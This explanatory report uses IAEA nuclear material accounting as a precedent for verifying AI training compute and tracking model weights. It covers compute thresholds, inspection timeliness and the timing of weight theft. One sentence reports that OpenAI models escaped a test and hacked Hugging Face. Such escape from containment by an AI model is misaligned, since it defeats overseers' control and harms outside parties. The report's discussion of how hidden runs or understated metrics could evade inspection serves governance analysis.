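# Nuclear Material Accounting as a Precedent for Tracking AI Model Weights and Training Compute

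## How nuclear safeguards work and what they would have to track in AI

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. National regulators apply their own safeguards to companies that hold this material. IAEA inspectors made their first field inspection in 1962. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of several governance regimes, observes that IAEA safeguards are now the precedent cited most often in writing on the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Such writing often compares the two fields only in general terms, noting that both technologies are dangerous and that one already has an inspectorate. Whether the precedent is useful depends on what the inspectors do and what they would track in AI instead of nuclear material.

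### Plutonium and reprocessing

A nuclear explosive needs material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction, which in practice means plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 (isotopes are forms of one element with different numbers of neutrons). Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors make it. About 99.3 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium-239 after capturing a neutron and undergoing two radioactive decays. Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore produces plutonium, even if its operator has no use for it.

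The plutonium in spent fuel is hard to get at. It makes up roughly one per cent of the fuel and is mixed with fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which are so radioactive that workers must handle the fuel by remote control behind thick shielding. Reprocessing removes that protection. Operators chop up the fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and use a solvent to extract the uranium and plutonium, leaving the fission products behind. They then usually convert the purified plutonium to an oxide powder, which can go into new fuel, including fuel for breeder reactors like the one the United States planned to build at Clinch River in Tennessee.

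Separated plutonium is especially hard to safeguard because it is closer to use in a bomb and harder to count. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) classes plutonium as a "direct use" material, meaning a state can make an explosive from it without further enrichment or transmutation. Plutonium in spent fuel belongs to the same class, but a weapon-maker would need more time and effort to use it.

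How hard nuclear material is to count depends on its physical form. A power reactor holds its fuel in assemblies, metal-clad bundles that an inspector can identify and count individually. A reprocessing plant holds plutonium as liquid and powder, some of which clings to pipes and filters. The operator has to measure the amount, and every measurement carries an error. If enough plutonium passes through the plant, the errors exceed the amount inspectors need to detect. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, describe how the IAEA and groups of states had to develop separate guidelines for very large reprocessing plants, because accounting alone could not detect the diversion over a year of one significant quantity. A significant quantity is the IAEA's approximate measure of the material needed for one bomb,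 which is 8 kg for plutonium.

### What states promise and what the IAEA checks

In a declaration of November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for "effective enforceable safeguards" on atomic energy, but conceded that no such system could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression. The first working safeguards came from exporters, who made the buyers of reactors and fuel promise peaceful use and in some cases sent their own inspectors to check. After the IAEA was founded in 1957, the exporters began to hand this work over to it. Early IAEA agreements covered only specified items, such as a particular reactor and its fuel. As Carlson and colleagues explain, a state could lawfully keep any other nuclear material outside the system.

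The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, closed that gap for most of the world. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A committee in which nearly fifty states took part then spent 82 meetings settling what the safeguards agreements should contain. The IAEA set out the result in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Agreements that follow it are called comprehensive safeguards agreements.

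INFCIRC/153 requires the state to run a national system that measures and records the nuclear material each facility receives, produces, ships and loses, and to declare the figures to the IAEA. The IAEA then verifies them, partly through its own measurements and observations, while making full use of the state's system and avoiding needless duplication. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must protect commercial secrets, and must not hamper the state's economic and technological development. AI developers would presumably insist on terms at least as protective.

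The IAEA has three main instruments. Material accounting compares the amount of material in a facility's records with the amount measured there. Containment and surveillance show whether anyone has moved or opened something since the last check. They consist mainly of seals, human observers, cameras, and movement, radiation and power monitors, according to a paper for the IAEA General Conference. In inspections, IAEA staff visit the facility to examine records, take samples and make measurements. INFCIRC/153 makes accounting a measure "of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance to complement it.

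According to Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, safeguards assume that a state that breaks its undertakings will cause anomalies, either in the physical world or in the records, and that inspectors should be able to detect them. If inspectors find none, the IAEA may conclude that the state has complied, and that conclusion is as credible as the checks are effective. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 exposed a weakness in this approach, because inspectors had learned little from declared facilities about undeclared ones. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main legal remedy. The assumption needs to be tested for AI, since a forbidden training run or a hidden copy of a model may not leave an anomaly that an outsider could find.

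The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. Each has volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection and may withdraw them, and when money is short the IAEA usually cuts these inspections first. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, are both among the five, so neither has been subject to comprehensive safeguards. Proposals to copy the IAEA for AI therefore ask both countries to accept controls that the treaty has never required of them.

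### Diversion and theft

Much confusion about the nuclear precedent comes from mixing up two ways in which material can go astray.

Diversion is an act by the state or operator that holds the material. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA defines it as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, inspectors do not have to prove that missing plutonium went into a weapon, which they could hardly ever do. A paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2022), uses the word in its ordinary sense of turning something to a different purpose, here one that the agreement prohibits.

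Diversion is hard to catch because the state that might divert the material also keeps the records. The IAEA has to plan for falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, tampering with its cameras, and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection.

Theft is removal by someone other than the lawful holder, such as an armed group or a dishonest employee. The state is a victim of theft, so it has good reason to keep honest accounts. Its own authorities provide the guards and vaults and vet the staff. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that the nuclear regime divides authority more clearly than any other in its sample, with verification and reporting handled internationally and domestic regulation and physical protection handled nationally. The IAEA does not guard the plant, though its inspections might reveal a theft afterwards.

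The word "safeguards" can be confusing because national regulators also use it for their own systems, where theft is a central concern, and because the IAEA's first safeguards document, from 1961, referred to preventing "loss or diversion" without separating the two.

The distinction between diversion and theft also applies to AI. It would be diversion if a government agreed to a limit on the training of AI models and then connived at a company exceeding it in a declared data centre. Hackers copying a company's model from its servers would be theft, which the company and its government want to prevent as much as anyone does. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would address diversion. For preventing the theft of models, the rules that national regulators impose on holders of plutonium are a better precedent.

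### Weights, chips and training runs

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose output for a given input depends on its weights, which are numbers. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with the file of weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model, so for practical purposes the file is the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

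Developers set the weights by training the model. The weights typically start at random values. The model makes a prediction (for a language model, the next fragment of a text), and developers measure the error and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. They repeat this an enormous number of times over a very large body of data. The whole process is called a training run, and a large one can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

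The chips are processors that do many multiplications and additions in parallel. Most descend from graphics processors made for video games. Companies install them in data centres, sometimes more than a hundred thousand at one site, and link them with fast cables so they can train a single model together. The same chips can also run finished models for customers, and a hall full of them looks much the same either way.

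Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at an average of a third of that rate, would reach 10^26 operations in about 35 days. With 10,000 of the same chips, the run would take nearly a year. A treaty could therefore limit training compute without specifying a type of chip, but it could not assume that only the biggest sites can reach the limit, because a smaller site can run for longer.

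A regime could track model weights, chips, or how developers use the chips. Tracking weights would mean knowing where a trained model's file is held and who has copies. Weights seem the natural counterpart to plutonium because both are the finished product, but plutonium cannot be duplicated. Inspectors can count chips, as they count fuel assemblies. Tracking chip use would mean establishing whether a data centre spent the past month on a large training run or on something permitted. The nearest nuclear parallel is what the IAEA calls misuse, as when a state inserts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor to make extra plutonium. The state is then breaking its agreement even though the reactor and all the declared fuel are where they should be.

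Existing proposals tend to focus on hardware. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs, such as runs above a set number of operations. It does not target weights. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for a counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools in model development and in computing. Its counterpart to the itemised list of nuclear material that every facility must submit is a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates the feasibility of this inventory as low for now because no body has the power to demand it.

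People worry about what an AI model can do, and none of the three measures that directly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopic ratios and detect traces of fissile material without being as capable as the people they inspect. Evaluators have no comparable way to judge a model's abilities. An AI regime would in practice track proxies, and the weaker the link between the proxy and the danger, the less assurance clean accounts would give. The link is close for plutonium because nobody can build a plutonium bomb without several kilograms of the metal.

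### The proposal for an "IAEA for AI"

The idea of an IAEA for AI reached a wide public in May 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just urged Congress to create an agency that would license large models, as Quartz reported. On 22 May, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far beyond human ability. The agency would inspect systems and require audits above some threshold of capability or computing resources, and they thought that tracking compute and energy use could make this workable. Scholars were already comparing such institutions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2023 catalogue by Maas and Villalobos of seven institutional models for governing AI, in which the IAEA was a recurrent example of the enforcement type. *Toward a Global Regime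 for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's verification system "a vital role model". In September 2026, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) drew on the governance of nuclear weapons in calling for similar efforts on AI.

Much of the debate since has been about whether such an agency is desirable or politically possible. Krawec notes that critics tend to reject the analogy at the level of the organisation, citing differences in technology, enforceability or the role of states. The more technical question is still open. If governments agreed to be checked, which of the IAEA's methods could establish where trained models are held and whether anyone is carrying out a large training run, and which work only because plutonium is a scarce metal that can be weighed?

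## How much is enough to matter, and how soon it must be noticed

Inspectors cannot investigate every missing gram, so the IAEA must decide in advance how large a loss it needs to detect, and how quickly. INFCIRC/153, the template for comprehensive safeguards agreements, gives the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. It puts no number on "timely" or "significant". The IAEA set those numbers later, and they largely determine how often inspectors visit a plant and how much they measure there.

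### The IAEA's figures

The IAEA sets a significant quantity for each type of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA warns against confusing this with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. A significant quantity also includes an allowance for material unavoidably lost in making a weapon.

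Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's estimates assume the state has already built the conversion plant, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. They leave out the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the device.

Timeliness goals, which limit how long a sudden diversion of one significant quantity may go unnoticed, are based on these conversion times. Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA wrote its Safeguards Criteria, rules on how often and how intensively to inspect each type of facility, and used the goals in the last column.

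| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide, other compounds, unused mixed fuel or scrap | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

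The figure for plutonium is still 8 kg when it is in spent fuel, because the radioactivity only delays its use in a weapon. Low-enriched uranium takes longest to turn into a weapon because the state would first have to enrich it further.

The goals determine how often inspectors must visit. If a state removes 8 kg of plutonium the day after inspectors leave, nobody will notice until they return, so the gap between visits cannot be longer than the timeliness goal. Inspectors working to the Criteria therefore visited stores of separated plutonium about once a month and spent fuel ponds about once every three months, while a plant with only low-enriched uranium could need just one visit a year.

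These visits are meant to detect abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once. A state could also take a little at a time until the total reaches 8 kg, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. To detect this, inspectors check the whole inventory at the end of each accounting period, usually about a year, and compare it with the records.

The Criteria assumed that any country might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever the IAEA knew about it. The agency has since relaxed this assumption and may inspect some material less often in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. It has lengthened the interval for spent fuel from three months to a year, since the fuel is of little use without a reprocessing plant. Planners now map the routes by which a particular state could acquire 8 kg of plutonium metal, for example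 by diverting spent fuel, secretly reprocessing it in a declared plant and converting it at a hidden site. They then estimate how much time each step leaves for detection.

### The dispute over 8 kg

Critics have long argued that 8 kg is too high. The plutonium devices exploded in New Mexico and over Nagasaki in 1945 each contained about 6 kg and yielded roughly 20,000 tonnes of TNT equivalent. In 1994 the US Department of Energy declassified the statement that 4 kg is hypothetically enough for one device.

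Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, pressed the point hardest, having already raised it as a witness against the Clinch River reactor. In a 1995 paper on the amounts of material that fission weapons need, he and his colleague Christopher Paine estimated that the 1945 design with a core of only 3 kg would still yield about 1,000 tonnes of TNT, a twentieth of the Nagasaki yield but enough to destroy the centre of a city. They estimated that the most skilled designers could get 1,000 tonnes from about 1 kg, and proposed cutting the IAEA's figure eightfold.

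US regulators already use a lower threshold than the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. Their strictest protection rules apply to a "formula quantity", which is a total of at least 5,000 grams, counting the uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium at its actual weight and plutonium and uranium-233 at 2.5 times theirs. For plutonium alone, the threshold is 2 kg. The US figure is lower partly because the rules are meant to prevent theft, and guarding a vault does not require measuring its contents to the nearest kilogram. The IAEA has to find diversion through the accounts, so its threshold cannot be much smaller than the amount its measurements can detect.

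The IAEA defends its 8 kg figure mainly on the ground that it is meant for a state making its first nuclear explosive. The agency's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of experts from member states, recommended the values with that case in mind. Such a state would probably use a conservative design and waste some material in manufacture. An allowance of 2 kg on top of the 6 kg used in 1945 would give 8 kg.

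The allowance for waste is the weaker part of this argument. Plutonium left over from casting and machining is scrap, and the IAEA's table gives one to three weeks for converting scrap into bomb parts. A state that loses 2 kg in manufacture can recover much of it. The point about a beginner's design is harder to dismiss, although a lot of information about implosion weapons has become public since 1945.

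Another argument against lowering the significant quantity is that inspectors would have to measure more items. Suppose a store holds 1,000 identical cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg must empty four of them. If inspectors measure *n* cans at random, the chance that they miss all four is roughly (1 − *n*/1000)<sup>4</sup>, so they need to measure about 160 for an even chance of catching the state. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, the state would need to empty only two cans, and inspectors would have to measure about 290 for the same chance. At 2 kg, it would need to empty only one, and they would have to measure 500. At the largest reprocessing plants, where accounting already cannot detect the loss of 8 kg, a lower figure would make the detection goal even harder to meet.

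Both sides have some reason to treat 8 kg as a planning tool. A state that diverts 5 kg has broken its agreement, and inspectors who look for 8 kg still have some chance of finding a smaller loss. The more serious weakness is that the Criteria set the goal for each facility separately. A state could take 3 kg from each of three plants and have 9 kg without reaching 8 kg at any of them. Planning by state instead of by plant reduces this problem if inspectors compare results across facilities.

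Cochran also challenged the timeliness goals. In a 2008 paper on timely detection, he argued that IAEA inspections cannot give adequate warning for separated plutonium and high-enriched uranium in states without nuclear weapons. As the table shows, a well-prepared state needs one to three weeks to convert plutonium oxide, but inspectors may take a month to notice that it is gone, so the bomb parts could be ready before the next visit. The IAEA can fairly answer that few states will have made every preparation its estimates assume, and that the prospect of even late exposure deters a state. But then monthly inspections serve more to deter a state from breaking out than to give others time to stop it.

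### Does AI have a significant quantity?

Both sides in the dispute over plutonium accept that a bomb requires some minimum amount, somewhere between 1 and 8 kg. An AI inspectorate would want to know the minimum amount of some resource that anyone would need to build a dangerous model. Lawmakers have so far chosen training compute as that resource.

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission may also designate a model below this threshold, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

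California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the line ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same number. These laws and a similar one in Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Training a model above the line breaks no law. The number determines who has to report, much as the formula quantity determines who has to post guards, and does not mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

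*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), treats the choice of which companies California's SB 53 should cover as one that officials still have to get right. The law requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year from January 2027. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

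The main threat to any fixed compute threshold is that training a model to a given level of performance takes less compute each year. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the trend held, developers in December 2026 could match the performance that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the order was issued with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below even the European threshold.

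In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without a single run above 10<sup>26</sup>, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A count of the operations in one final run leaves out much of this compute.

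Kaplan's disclosure also affects the argument over where to set a new threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, notes that Anthropic has wanted to lower the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> since June. A draft federal bill with that figure was circulating in Washington by October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually cover far smaller start-ups. In late November he added that 10<sup>25</sup> was about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). For most of the 2026 Claude models the gap is less than tenfold. His worry about small companies is still reasonable, because a threshold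 low enough to cover the leading models will cover more firms each year as computing gets cheaper. The plutonium cans present a similar problem, since a lower figure means many more things to check.

The consequences could be worse for an international agreement than for state laws. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called the news bad for most proposals that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that governments watch every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training fits into smaller clusters, governments will miss some of them. Counting reinforcement learning would not fix the threshold, since Anthropic's figure already includes it.

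Compute limits may still be useful. Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its 2026 models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks the largest probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He guesses that the newest methods get about three times as much out of the same compute, so repeating a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would still take about 10<sup>26</sup>. His reasoning is sound even if his numbers are off. The relevant figure for a limit is the compute that a particular dangerous ability requires, which may be well above what the average new model uses.

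The second reason is that savings at the frontier may not carry over to small projects. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) argues that many improvements in training help little or not at all in small runs and become useful only as the run grows. In its invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. To the extent that this is right, a clandestine developer with a small cluster gains less from published methods than the headline trend implies.

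Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on this measure. A lower loss generally means a stronger model, however much compute the developer used. But Kaplan objects that pretraining loss misses everything a model gains after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, so a limit between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

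He also points out that developers could easily make their loss look worse, for instance by changing how they end the training run, and would lose little by it because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a finished model look less capable is harder, since the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about what the model can do. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track general capability, tests of specific dangers and the share of AI research that AI systems do. Several imperfect indicators would serve a laboratory better than one, but they would not give outside inspectors a single threshold like 8 kg to check for in a data centre.

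An AI inspectorate could still adopt a significant quantity of compute, as long as everyone understood that the figure was temporary. It would be the number of hidden computing operations that could produce a model the parties had agreed not to build. Experts would have to revise it perhaps once a year, whereas the IAEA has kept its figure for plutonium for decades.

### The time between loss and use

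For a forbidden training run, the equivalent of conversion time is the length of the run. The table gives that length for the chips in the earlier example, which average a third of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

| Chips | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 year | About 9.5 years |
| 10,000 | 35 days | About 1 year |
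| 100,000 | 3.5 days | 35 days |

Monthly inspections would probably catch a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in progress, even at the largest site in the table, but that site could start and finish a run of 10<sup>25</sup> between visits. As the threshold falls, the time available to detect a run shrinks in proportion.

A developer could also spread the run out, as in protracted diversion. A site with 100,000 of these chips performs about 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year, so a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations spread over a year would use one per cent of its capacity. Whether inspectors could detect the missing one per cent depends on how well they can measure what the chips did, which is a separate problem.

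Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training, so stopping a run halfway does not erase its progress. A half-trained model often works, though less well than a finished one, and developers can resume training from a saved copy at another site. Detection is therefore timely only if it comes early in the run or if the saved copies can be secured along with the chips.

A developer can use a model as soon as training ends, unless a rule makes it wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that laboratories wait some days after training before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, to leave time for safety tests. An agreement could require a similar delay to create a conversion time where none exists naturally. The delay would only constrain developers that had declared the run, since one hiding a run from inspectors would be unlikely to observe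 it.

A theft of weights must be noticed much sooner than a theft of plutonium. Someone who steals 1 kg of plutonium may not have enough for a bomb, and someone who steals 8 kg of oxide still needs weeks of chemistry and metalwork in a plant that few thieves have. A small fragment of a weight file may also be useless. But a thief with the complete file and the software to run it needs only suitable hardware, which for a one-terabyte model can be one or two servers that cloud companies rent out by the hour. If the developer built the model for unusual chips, adapting it might take some days of engineering. If the file is encrypted, the thief also needs the key, and until then encryption protects the weights much as radioactivity protects the plutonium in spent fuel. Encryption adds no delay if the thief steals the key along with the file.

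Most of the available warning time therefore falls before the theft is complete. A terabyte (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. A thief who kept to one megabit per second to avoid attention would need about three months. Timely detection of weight theft means noticing the copying while it is under way, so the developer's own staff and systems have to do it, within minutes or hours. International inspectors on a monthly timetable would arrive too late. A holder that diverts its own model to a forbidden use may not need to copy anything, so inspectors would have to watch what the model does.

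Discovering a theft late still has some value. The developer can fix the security flaw before the thief comes back for the next model, and governments can warn people the stolen model could harm, such as the maintainers of software it might help to attack. A stolen model also goes out of date. Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 175.8 on the company's capability index in August 2026 and 186.3 in November, according to 机器之心, so a rival laboratory that stole the August model would have been well behind three months later, though the model would have been just as useful to a thief who wanted to break into hospital networks.

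## Closing the books on plutonium: the material balance and its errors

Material accounting, the first of the IAEA's three instruments, is ordinary stocktaking. Measurement errors determine how small a loss it can reveal.

### The material balance

To account for nuclear material, the IAEA first divides a plant into material balance areas. It must be possible to measure every transfer into or out of each area and, when necessary, the stock inside. A reprocessing plant may have three: one where workers receive, chop up and dissolve the spent fuel, one for chemical separation, and one for storing the purified product.

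Usually once a year, the operator stops the process, cleans out the equipment as far as possible and measures everything left in the area. The result goes into a simple sum:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

MUF stands for material unaccounted for, which US documents call inventory difference. The opening inventory is the stock the operator measured last time. Receipts include any other increase, such as plutonium made in a reactor, and shipments include any other decrease, such as measured and discarded waste. If an area opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg, the books show 250 kg. If the operator then finds only 247 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

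A material balance can also show more plutonium than expected. In 2005, the operator of Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant found a surplus of 0.6 kg, according to *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power. The apparent surplus came from small measurement errors.

Where all the material is in identifiable items such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums, as at most reactors, the operator only has to count them. The MUF should then be exactly zero, and any other value means that someone has made a clerical mistake or an item is missing. Inspectors still have to check that the items are genuine, for instance by measuring the radiation they give off.

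Bulk material is loose liquid, gas or powder, or a mass of small pieces, such as fuel pellets, that nobody numbers individually. The operator has to weigh it or measure its volume, then take samples and analyse them, and every step adds an error. In a reprocessing plant, spent fuel arrives as items and plutonium oxide leaves as items, in sealed cans. In between, the plutonium is in bulk form, so the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) to be other than zero, even when the operator is honest and runs the plant well.

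Measurement error is only one possible cause of a MUF. Plutonium may also stick to the inside of pipes, an operator may forget to record a loss, or someone may have taken some of it, and the MUF alone does not show which of these happened. The IAEA recognises two main ways a diverter could conceal the removal. One is to empty a container and leave the records unchanged, in the hope that inspectors will not measure that container. The other, which the agency calls "diversion into MUF", is to take the material and report the smaller closing inventory truthfully, so that the loss looks like measurement error. An auditor would find no false entry in those records. The diverter can also reduce the MUF by overstating the plutonium discarded as waste, so inspectors need to check the waste too.

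### How large a loss the errors can hide

If a plant had lost nothing and its operator could close the same balance many times, the MUF results would scatter around zero. The standard deviation, σ, measures the width of that scatter, and about 68 per cent of the results would fall within one σ of zero.

To estimate σ, the operator combines the errors in all four terms of the sum. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the operator squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. Errors of 3 kg and 4 kg, for example, combine to 5 kg. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next, and repeating the measurement averages them out. Systematic errors, such as the error from a badly calibrated instrument, are the same every time, so repeating the measurement does not reduce them.

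Inspectors then choose a value of MUF above which they will raise an alarm. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995), a study for Congress, explains the reasoning. If the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they set the threshold at 1.645σ, because only 5 per cent of results from a plant with no losses would exceed it. If someone has taken an amount *d*, the results scatter around *d* instead of zero, with the same standard deviation. For 95 per cent of them to exceed the threshold, *d* must be another 1.645σ above it. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95 per cent probability is therefore 3.29σ.

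Smaller losses can also set off the alarm. For a plant with a σ of 80 kg, the chances are as follows.

| Plutonium taken | Multiple of σ | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 0.1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 1 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 2 | 64% |
| 234 kg | 2.93 | 90% |
| 263 kg | 3.29 | 95% |

Inspectors could lower the alarm line to catch smaller losses. In the Office of Technology Assessment's example, a plant has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a 16 kg loss, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Halving the alarm line gives it a 79 per cent chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, but raises the false alarm rate to 21 per cent. Lyman (2005) argues in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the public would accept the extra false alarms, because people put up with many at airports after the attacks of September 2001, and the theft of enough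 plutonium for a bomb is a worse prospect.

Each false alarm at a plutonium plant may mean stopping production to look for material that isn't missing. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) warn in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that operators who face too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch the detection system off. Lowering the alarm threshold also helps little when σ is large. With a σ of 80 kg, halving the threshold raises the chance of an alarm to 21 per cent if nothing is missing and to between 23 and 24 per cent if 8 kg is missing, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from an alarm about a loss of that size. The IAEA has instead raised the threshold and now typically sets the false-alarm probability at 1 per cent, which increases the detectable loss to about 4σ.

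### A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes a year

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If the fuel contains 1 per cent plutonium, the plant would separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects an error of 1 per cent of throughput when closing the balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant, which here is 80 kg. The smallest loss detectable with 95 per cent probability over a year is then about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

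Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a calculation of this kind in 1990 in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation group in Washington. According to Lyman, Miller used Rokkasho as his example and calculated 246 kg. The small difference from 264 kg corresponds to slightly less plutonium in the fuel.

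| Calculation | Plutonium handled in a year | One σ, at 1% | Loss detectable at 95% | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel with 1% plutonium | 8.0 t | 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |
| Miller, 1990 | about 7.5 t | about 75 kg | 246 kg | 31 |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | 6.4 t | 64 kg | 211 kg | 26 |

Because the error is a percentage of the throughput, inspectors can detect a smaller loss at a smaller plant. On the same assumptions, Tokai, which could reprocess 90 tonnes a year, would have a σ of about 9 kg and a detectable loss of about 30 kg. The same scaling would apply to any flow that inspectors can measure only to within a percentage, including the operations that chips perform in a data centre.

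The IAEA knew about these errors. Until the late 1980s it used an "accountancy verification goal" for each plant, which was the larger of 8 kg or 3.3 per cent of the plutonium the plant handled in a year. For a plant handling 8 tonnes a year, the goal was 264 kg. The agency was in effect setting the goal at what its measurements could achieve. It left the goal out of the safeguards criteria it introduced in 1991, but this did not reduce the measurement errors. Lyman suggests that the change could have been a way of concealing how poorly accounting performs.

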